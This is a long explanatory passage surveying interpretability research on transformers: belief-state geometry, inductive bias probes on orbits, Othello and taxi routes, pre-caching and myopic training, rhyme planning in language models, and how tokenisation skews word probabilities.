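Belief states for realistic text would be enormous. If a text depends on several unknowns, such as its topic, the writer's mood and the speaker, a full belief state needs a probability for every combination of them. With N unknowns that each have three possible values, there are 3ᴺ combinations, and their probabilities take 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions because they must sum to one. A model that tracked each unknown separately would need only 2N dimensions.

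Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer represents the parts of a process jointly or separately (a factored representation). They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint representation would need 242 dimensions and a factored one 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states. The parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a change in the belief about one part barely moved the representation of the others.

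The main experiments used hidden states of 120 numbers, which is too few for the joint representation. Models with 480 gave similar results, so limited capacity alone doesn't explain the outcome.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts are independent given the observed token. To break this independence, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer then can't tell whether a token is genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five parts. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even where this made their predictions less accurate. With heavier noise, the representations later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. So for part of training, a model can lack information that would lower its loss, because a simpler arrangement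 is easier to learn first.

These experiments show how a transformer arranges several beliefs. They neither strengthen nor weaken the 2024 result on information beyond the next token, because each part's belief state corresponds exactly to the distribution of its next output.

There is less evidence from more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while one of eight directions, arranged in a ring, was added to its hidden states to influence its word choice. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text alone and probed it for the probability that each direction was active.

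The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the probe named the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text would name it 76% of the time. Another model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, scored an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the style of recent tokens, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the directions follow one another. The active direction also affects the next token, so tracking it would be useful even to a model that kept only next-token information.

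In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Nobody had planted a known structure in the model's training text, so Levinson did not know in advance what the belief states would be about. The method looked for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with a few corners, and it found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the model's output better than any single feature did. This happened in none of three randomly assembled groups.

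Levinson also pushed the hidden state towards a corner and checked whether the text that followed matched that corner's apparent meaning. Only one of the five groups had corners with meanings clear enough for this test. Its corners appeared to stand for first, second and third person, and it scored higher than any other group tested. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners, not in the interior, where the model would be representing uncertainty. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

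### Testing what a model does with a new task

The studies so far look for information in hidden states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead look at how a trained model learns something new. They reason that a few examples never determine a rule completely, so a learner fills in the rest according to its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should prefer rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

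Their inductive bias probe works as follows when the world has a limited number of states, such as board positions. The researchers assign each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled examples, meaning that they continue its training on the new task, and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and calculate two scores:

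- respecting state = how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction
- distinguishing state = 1 − how often two inputs in different states get the same prediction

On both measures, a score of 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. A model needs to do well on both, because one that gave the same answer to every input would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states from each other.

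A standard probe can find several different descriptions of the state in the same model, and Vafa and colleagues argue that probing can't show which one the model uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher records the state. In Othello, a board game played with black and white tiles, probes gave different results when the board was recorded by colour and when it was recorded by whose turn it was. The inductive bias probe avoids this dependence because it uses only whether two states are the same.

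The best-known experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each token stood for one of 7,000 intervals along a coordinate axis. The model predicted planets' positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

For states that vary continuously, the probe tests whether the fine-tuned model makes similar predictions for inputs in similar states. The model often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

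The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples each gave a different formula, all equally meaningless. A simpler learner that received the true state as input recovered Newton's law every time. Training the transformer on systems of just two bodies with similar masses did not help.

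The second test world is a line of up to five positions. An agent on the line can step left, step right or stay put, but can't step off either end. The third is the board game Othello. The table gives the scores for a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Models labeled "untrained" started the new tasks from random parameters.

| Model | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
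|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line, the trained transformer scored lower than the other four trained architectures on both measures. One would expect this if recurrent networks must keep a belief state and transformers need not, but the pattern did not hold in Othello. There, training on next moves lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62 and did not raise its score for respecting them.

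### The next-token partition

Vafa and colleagues propose that training leads the models to treat some boards alike. The next-token partition groups two situations together when they allow the same next tokens. It divides a line of five positions into three groups: position 1, where the agent can't step left; position 5, where it can't step right; and positions 2, 3 and 4, where it can make any move. Positions 2 and 3 differ only in their futures, because one step left takes the agent to the end of the line from position 2 but not from position 3.

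To test the idea, the researchers split the second score into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. Every model they tested was more likely to give matching predictions for the two states in a pair when their legal moves were the same, and the gap was statistically significant both on the line and in Othello.

They also fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the whole board from the moves so far. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. A model can make such errors and still choose a legal next move.

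The partition is only a rough guide to what the loss rewards, because it ignores probabilities. In the process with the fixed 0, the fixed 1 and the random bit, either bit can come next whether the model has seen nothing or a lone "1". But the probability of a 0 is 1/2 after nothing and 2/3 after a lone "1", so a good predictor has to separate the two situations even though the partition does not. On the line, where moves in the training data were drawn evenly from the legal ones, the partition and the next-token distribution group situations in the same way.

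When Vafa and colleagues trained the models on other functions of the Othello board, such as which colour had more tiles, the models with higher scores on the probe tended to learn them better.

### Two replies about the planets

In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. They repeated the planet experiment and also fitted a linear probe to the original model's hidden states, without changing its parameters. On orbits unlike those in training, the probe's outputs followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had changed the later layers most. These layers had lost quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and the model had come to rely on constants such as mass.

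Fine-tuning can also overstate what the original model represented. For a simulated supernova that the original models predicted poorly, a fully fine-tuned model estimated the energy with much smaller errors than a probe on the original hidden states did, apparently because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence that a failure after fine-tuning doesn't mean the model lacked the information. But it doesn't refute the claim about inductive bias. If a model represents distance and then discards it while learning to predict a force that depends on distance, it has not used the information it had. The linear probe also doesn't show whether the model uses force to predict orbits.

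In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original model failed to learn Newton's law, but blame its setup. The setup divides each axis into 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are unrelated when training starts, so the model must learn from data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R² of only about 0.86. The predictions preserved which quarter of an orbit a planet was in but scrambled the positions within each quarter. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't compute gravity without accurate distances. However, they tested only the input vectors, and later layers must have recovered much of the geometry, because the model predicted positions accurately.

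Their second explanation is more relevant to belief states. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to stabilise the predictions, and varied how many past positions each model could use. With 100 positions, the models in effect learned Kepler's description of the orbit. The shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the hidden states (R² about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, the models in effect learned Newton's description, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

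In these simulations the sun's pull was always the same, so a planet's position and velocity determine the rest of its orbit. The ellipse, together with the planet's place on it and direction of motion, also determines the rest of the orbit. The loss on positions doesn't favor velocities and forces over ellipses, and the ellipse models made smaller errors over long stretches because they were less sensitive to noise. A model can therefore represent enough to predict an orbit indefinitely and still be poorly prepared for a task about force. Vafa and colleagues tested for one description of the state, so a low score may mean that the model has learned another.

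### How far the results conflict

In 2024, Shai and colleagues decoded belief states from a transformer in small artificial languages. Hu and colleagues proved that an optimal predictor need not have a belief state in its final hidden state. The two results are compatible because, in the second process that Shai and colleagues studied, the belief states were spread across layers and missing from the last one.

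It is harder to explain why a model would confuse two boards when it learns a new task (extrapolation) if its hidden states distinguish them (decoding). The amount of data is part of the explanation. Shai and colleagues fitted their regression with the correct belief state for a large number of inputs, so it could pick up small differences between hidden states. Vafa and colleagues supplied only 100 examples. With so few, a model is likely to generalise along the largest differences between its hidden states, and those may reflect which moves are legal.

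*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found this arrangement in another model. In 2024, Vafa and a partly different team had trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but its routes implied a tangled street map. The team concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann and colleagues found directions for 4,516 Manhattan intersections in that model's hidden states. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used them to choose its moves. The researchers altered the hidden state so that it encoded an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could check, in at least one test, the model's next move was the one that led from that intersection to the destination.

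The directions for intersections with the same legal moves tended to lie close together, and 91% were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. So the model represented both the individual intersections and the coarser grouping by legal next token.

The model's signal for the taxi's current position weakened on long routes when the taxi was far from its destination, and the signal for a similar intersection could then exceed it. These mistakes were often harmless because the two intersections usually allowed the same moves, so the next turn was still legal and the model could recover the taxi's true position from earlier hidden states. The taxi turned where there was no street only when the model confused intersections with different exits. It made such a turn on 8.5% of routes in the test that had produced the tangled map. Strengthening the correct signal, or removing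 the interfering ones, made illegal turns much less likely.

Beckmann and colleagues did not examine Othello, but the same arrangement in an Othello model would explain both sets of findings. A probe trained on plenty of labels could recover individual boards, while a model fine-tuned on a hundred examples would generalise from one board to others with the same legal moves. Such a model represents individual boards partly because each position receives gradients from later ones.

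## Why models compute things the next token does not need

Training scores a model at each position on its prediction of the next token. Information in the hidden state that this prediction does not need does not lower the loss at that position. Yet models trained on Othello and on taxi routes encode squares and intersections that do not affect which moves are legal next.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it there. A feature can be useful at one position but not at another. For example, knowing whether a sentence's subject is singular helps predict the next token just before the verb, but hardly helps in the middle of a long word.

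Training changes a model only through the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. If training builds a feature the model doesn't need for predicting the next token, some part of the gradient must have led to it, and Rofin and colleagues worked out which part.

### Three routes

In "The perplexing cat sat on the mat," the model predicts "sat" from the hidden state at "cat." If it predicts "sat" badly, the correction passes back through that hidden state, a process called direct learning.

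Suppose a model is training on "The cat sat on the mat" and predicts "mat" badly. If attention drew on "cat" when making that prediction, the gradient from the error also flows back to the computation at "cat". Through this process, called pre-caching, the model can learn to compute information at "cat" that helps it predict "mat", even if that information doesn't help it predict "sat".

The remaining route is circuit sharing. Each layer of a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. When an error in another sentence changes those parameters, it also changes what the layers compute at "cat", even though the hidden state at "cat" did not contribute to that error.

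To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient. This operation leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but treats one chosen hidden state as a constant when the gradient is worked out, so no correction can pass through it. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss at position j, and let gⱼ* be the same gradient with the hidden state at position i, after some chosen layer, held constant. Then:

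direct = gᵢ − gᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (gⱼ − gⱼ*), over positions j after i

shared = Σ gⱼ*, over all positions

Subtracting gⱼ* from gⱼ leaves only the corrections that passed through the chosen hidden state. The two gradients are equal for positions before i, because causal attention prevents position i from affecting earlier positions. The three parts therefore add up to the whole gradient.

### Blocking the routes

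Researchers can find out what a route contributes by training a model without it. Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). Later positions can still read earlier hidden states through attention, but errors at later positions can't change how the model computes those states. Rofin and colleagues blocked circuit sharing by giving the model one set of parameters for the first ten positions and another for the rest.

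They tried both on two toy tasks. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of whichever was most frequent. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help the model predict the next one. In Conditioned Majority, the second part repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the random part. A model can solve this in two steps. Its first layer marks every position whose preceding token is "A", and its second layer looks up the marked positions. The marks don't help the model predict the random tokens, but the second step depends on them.

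In both tasks, probes recovered the useless feature least reliably when both routes were blocked, and more reliably when either was open. Myopic models, which have pre-caching blocked, also did worse on the harder task, Conditioned Majority. Their accuracy was 0.76, while the other models reached at least 0.99. Every model scored at least 0.96 on Majority, which needs only one attention step that direct learning can train. In Conditioned Majority, the first step is useful only once the second step uses it, and myopic training prevents the second step's training signal from reaching the first.

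### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

Blocking a route changes the whole model, so Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributes during ordinary training. They first train a model and fit a probe, which gives a direction w for the feature. They then repeat the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. At each step they compare the current hidden state with the final one:

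mismatch = ½ (w · h_now − w · h_final)²

They calculate how much each of the three parts of the gradient reduces this mismatch, and add up the results over the training run. A positive total means that the part pushed the feature towards its final form.

They applied this to a small transformer trained on random Othello games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its tile would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's contribution.

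| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are positive, so the model still learns these squares, though less well. Probes read useful squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. This helps explain Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello models tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

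The shared contribution to useless squares appears to be larger than the pre-cached one. If so, the model encodes a square that doesn't matter now mainly because the same layers learned to track squares for positions where they do matter, and less because the square will matter for a later move. These figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Rofin and colleagues also found that the balance between direct and pre-cached contributions varied noisily during a game.

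### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Later positions can use an earlier hidden state even if training never optimized that state for later predictions. To predict "sat", a model has to represent that the subject is a cat, and the same information helps it predict "mat" three tokens later. Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that help most with the present prediction happen to be the ones that later predictions need.

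They test this by measuring the myopia gap, the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are the full explanation, the gap should be close to zero.

In one synthetic task, a model should benefit greatly from computing values before it needs them. At each position, it receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help at the current position, but if the model doesn't do this in advance, it has to compute ten sines at once at a later position where the switch is on.

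With the switch always on, a two-layer transformer had a loss of 0.0074 after ordinary training and 1.26 after myopic training, the same loss as a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, when the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The loss in that case was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training.

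The gap was far smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million short passages of web text.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

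Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats. It lowered the myopic model's loss by 1.93 nats, about 94% as much, even though that model's hidden states had not been trained to be useful at later positions. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there are few earlier positions to use, and worse after that.

The model in the third row could use all its own computation to predict the next token, because the ordinary model supplied the hidden states for earlier positions. This improved its predictions by only 0.02 nats, so an ordinary model of this size loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens.

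Hidden states can contain many useless features even when the myopia gap is small. Myopic training still allows circuit sharing, so a myopic model can compute features at positions where they don't help.

Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching became more important with size in the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started every model from an existing checkpoint. The myopic versions therefore started with whatever pre-caching ordinary training had produced, and the experiment measured how well they adapted to losing the training signal for it.

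### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The 0.76-nat difference means the myopic models typically gave the true next token less than half the probability that the ordinary models did.

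This gap is about six times the one for GPT-2, so model size can't be the only cause. The texts were different, and the story models trained for only 1,000 steps. Part of the gap may reflect slower learning under myopic training, although the two losses separated very early and stayed apart.

Probes for simple syntax, such as parts of speech and grammatical roles like subject and object, did about equally well on both kinds of model. In the ordinary models, direct learning contributed more than pre-caching to these features at every layer. This makes sense because a word's grammatical role is a strong clue to what kind of word can follow it.

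The result was different for another feature, how far through the original story each token was. The researchers probed for this in excerpts that started at random points in a story. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did, and its contribution rose sharply partway through training. Knowing how far a story has progressed probably does little to help predict the next token in most places, but it could help predict many later ones.

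Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. Their evidence is that a myopic model has a higher loss, which does not show whether its stories would be incoherent, or in what way.

### A ratio for finished models

Retraining a large model to trace its gradients is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues devised a rougher test that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature from the hidden state at one position and measure how much each later prediction changes, using the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. Then:

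Q = total change in predictions after the next token / change in the prediction of the next token

The higher a feature's Q, the more it affects later tokens rather than the next one. Near the end of training, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. This approximation assumes that the model already predicts perfectly, and it does not cover earlier stages of training.

They applied the test to features of Gemma 2 2B from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. For each feature, they chose texts that activated it strongly, removed the feature at its most active position and compared the predictions that followed. After they excluded features with little effect on any prediction, 14,565 remained.

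The ratio Q varied widely between features. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, which fits its role, since the word after "An" must begin with a vowel sound. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. When the researchers strengthened features with a high Q, the model produced more code and punctuation.

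Breadcrumbs alone can't easily explain a Q in the thousands, because the feature barely affects the prediction at the position where it is most active. Pre-caching could have built the feature, but so could direct learning at other positions, where the feature does help predict the next token. Circuit sharing could then have carried it over to this position.

### Reading future tokens from a hidden state

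Earlier researchers found that a probe on one hidden state can sometimes predict tokens several positions ahead. Pre-caching is a natural explanation, and Rofin and colleagues tested it on Gemma. They trained linear maps from a hidden state to the tokens up to five positions after the next one, then checked whether these maps relied mainly on features with a high Q.

The correlation was negative for every distance. The features that contributed most to reading future tokens also tended to affect the next token directly. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, since neighbouring predictions need similar information.

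That is a reasonable conclusion about look-ahead, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare. A linear map can use only information that already indicates particular future tokens. A feature that marks the start of a class definition might be essential to later computation without indicating any particular token, so this kind of test would tend to miss it.

### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

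Discussions of whether language models are short-sighted, or myopic, often conflate different ideas. A 2023 post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes three of them.

Next-token training can teach a model to consider the future, because doing so can improve its prediction of the next token. For example, to predict a strong chess player's next move, a model may need to work out how the opponent would reply. Working out that reply lowers the loss on the next token, so training on that token's loss alone rewards it.

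A model could also be short-sighted in the sense that it never gives up accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better. The post argues that ordinary training does not produce this kind of model either, because gradients flow back through attention. When the next token is easy, a model can use its spare computation to prepare for harder ones. Commenters on the post point out that a trade-off arises only because the model's capacity is limited, since a model with unlimited capacity could predict the current token and prepare for later ones perfectly.

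The author trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and reports that myopia reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more in larger ones. But the post gives no numbers for this effect, and the author asks readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence. The later results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this, and their figure of 0.02 nats suggests that a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 sacrifices very little accuracy on its current prediction.

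In the third sense, which the post calls consequence-blindness, a model ignores the effects of its own outputs. Suppose one possible next token always leads to text that is easy to predict, and another leads to text that is hard to predict. A model that was writing the text could make its later predictions easier by choosing the first. In training, favouring that token doesn't help, because the text already exists and teacher forcing always supplies the true token. So next-token training on human text rewards a model for computing information that helps it predict later tokens, but not for choosing tokens that would make later text easier to predict.

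This argument weakens when the training text includes language model output, because the text then partly depends on how such models behave. A short-sighted objective also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model, because the model may generalise in some other way.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from rhymed verse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

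Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans, or the model doesn't always make one.

Planning a rhyme doesn't necessarily require pre-caching. Human poets often choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a good guess at the rhyme helps predict the words before it. Direct learning could then reward a model for representing a rhyme such as "rabbit" early in the line.

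In a simpler case, planning a later word helps a model predict the very next token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Alibaba's open Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". Models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing them made "an" less likely.

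Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to produce earlier words that prepare for that one (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from a hidden state does not satisfy either condition.

### Where the rhyme is stored

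Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models keep a plan at the line break, as Claude seemed to. They took pairs of poems whose first lines ended in different rhymes, copied the hidden state at the line break from one poem into the other, and counted how often the second line switched rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the line switched rhyme 63% of the time when they copied the state at the most effective layer. It switched 57% of the time when they copied only the outputs of five attention heads, which bring information from the last word of the first line to the line break.

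In the other 13 models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, copying the line-break state had almost no effect. Yet in the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could read the coming rhyme much more easily at the line break than one token later. Information about the rhyme had reached the line break, but the models kept using the hidden state at the rhyming word.

Jacopin tested four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In one model, adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. In a separate test, replacing the entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the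 Claude result extends, and does not claim to refute it. The models are far smaller than Claude, and most of the tests could detect only features that promote a word directly.

Intervening at the last word of the first line has a much more general effect. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did this in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between hidden states at the ends of lines with two different rhymes, and added it at that one position. Usually, the second line then took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. But this alone is weak evidence of a plan, because a model could attend back to that word when producing the rhyme. Changing the word's representation would then change the rhyme, much as changing the word in the prompt would.

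The words leading up to the rhyme are more informative. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have led towards it. Steered lines led towards their new rhyme at about the same rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan, though more weakly.

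Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. They found that the models mostly retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line, by attending back to the end of the first. Steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time and also changed the words before it, but those new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did.

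Maar and colleagues also included Qwen3 models, so the difference between the tests may explain part of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, so the steering could have supplied the rhyme whatever came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the words of the second line as the only clue. Their test is better at detecting a weak influence on those words, but it doesn't show that a model has settled on a particular word before it starts the line.

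None of these experiments traced the gradients, so they can't show which route produced the features. The sound of a line's last word is a good candidate for pre-caching, because it barely helps predict the comma or line break that follows, but the next line depends on it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning is so limited. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a", its loss rises at that one token. The training text still supplies the correct "an" as the next input, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. A model generating its own text would have to continue from "a", and either make a grammatical error or use a different noun. Hanna and Ameisen expect that training a model on text it has written, as reinforcement learning does, may put more pressure on it to plan.

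## Why predicting tokens is not the same as predicting words

The training objective scores a model on tokens, but people who study models usually ask about words. A researcher who treats a token's probability as a word's probability can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A model can also give the same characters different probabilities just because the tokeniser splits them differently. Both problems start with how developers build the vocabulary.

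### Building a vocabulary from frequent pairs

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation model with a limited vocabulary could handle words that weren't in its training data.

The vocabulary starts as a list of single characters or, in most newer tokenisers, bytes. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

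Sennrich and colleagues give a toy corpus that contains "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The pairs "e + s" and "s + t" both occur 9 times, more than any other. Merging "e + s" gives "es", and merging "es + t", which also occurs 9 times, gives "est". The next merges are "l + o" and "lo + w", with 7 occurrences each. After these four merges, the tokeniser cuts the words like this:

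low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The word "lowest" never appeared in the corpus, but the tokenizer can still split it into "low" and "est".

Frequency alone decides each merge. The token "est" is an English suffix, but "es" and "lo" entered the vocabulary the same way. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, describe such procedures as entirely agnostic to meaning. When they split a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* using a 700-token vocabulary, most of the tokens were words, but others included the ending "ion" and the phrase "she had".

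That phrase could become a token because their tokeniser, unlike most, did not split the text at spaces first. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that most tokenisers first divide text into chunks that roughly match words, numbers and punctuation marks, and that merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. So tokens usually stop at word boundaries because developers added a rule, and frequency determines only how each word is split.

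### Where the difficulty falls

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, use the example of "hello", which can be a single token or the two tokens "he" and "llo". Suppose its probability in some context is 0.01. As a single token, it costs 4.61 nats. As two tokens, its probability is a product:

p(hello) = p(he) × p(llo | he)

If hardly any other text starting with "he" fits the context, p(he) might be 0.0105 and p(llo | he) about 0.95. The loss is then 4.56 nats on the first piece and 0.05 on the second. The total is the same, but nearly all the uncertainty is in predicting "he", as it was with "perplex" in "perplexing".

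The loss is divided differently between the two pieces if the pronoun "he" would also fit. If p(he) is 0.04, the loss is 3.22 nats on the first piece and 1.39 on "llo", which now has a probability of 0.25. The loss and the training pressure at a single position therefore depend partly on where the tokeniser splits the text. At "he", information about how the word continues helps reduce the loss, while information about the rest of the sentence mostly helps later predictions.

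This effect is strongest in models that read single bytes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained a byte-level model and an ordinary subword model, each with a billion parameters. In the byte model, 56.6% of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, compared with 16.3% in the subword model when each token's loss was spread over its bytes. The byte model also had more bytes with a loss above 4 bits, 7.4% compared with 2.4%. When the researchers averaged the byte model's losses over the spans of subword tokens, the two distributions nearly matched, so most of the difference came from how the text was grouped.

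### Where a word ends

In most current models, the space before a word is part of the word's first token. A token such as " farm" therefore shows where a word starts but not where it ends. Suppose a tokeniser splits " farmer" into " farm" and "er", and " farmhouse" into " farm" and "house". After "The old", the probability of " farm" then covers "farm", "farmer" and "farmhouse". The word continues if the next token is "er" or "house", and ends if the next token starts with a space.

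Many researchers have calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) prove that the resulting word probabilities can sum to more than one. If a model is certain of " farm" and then certain of "er", this method gives both "farm" and "farmer" a probability of 1.

Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens can never rank "matron" above "mat" if the tokenizer splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", because p(ron | mat) is at most 1. Yet after "I was a", "matron" is clearly the more plausible word. In "I was a mat in France", part of the penalty for the odd word "mat" falls on "in", because "ron" is a much likelier next token.

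Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem independently and derived a correction. For a word w to come next, the text must continue with the tokens of w, and w must then end. Let B(x) be the total probability, after the text x, of every token that starts a new word, plus the probability that the text ends. Then:

p(past, then w as a whole word) = p(past) × p(tokens of w | past) × B(past + w)

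p(past, with its last word finished) = p(past) × B(past)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the probability of the word:

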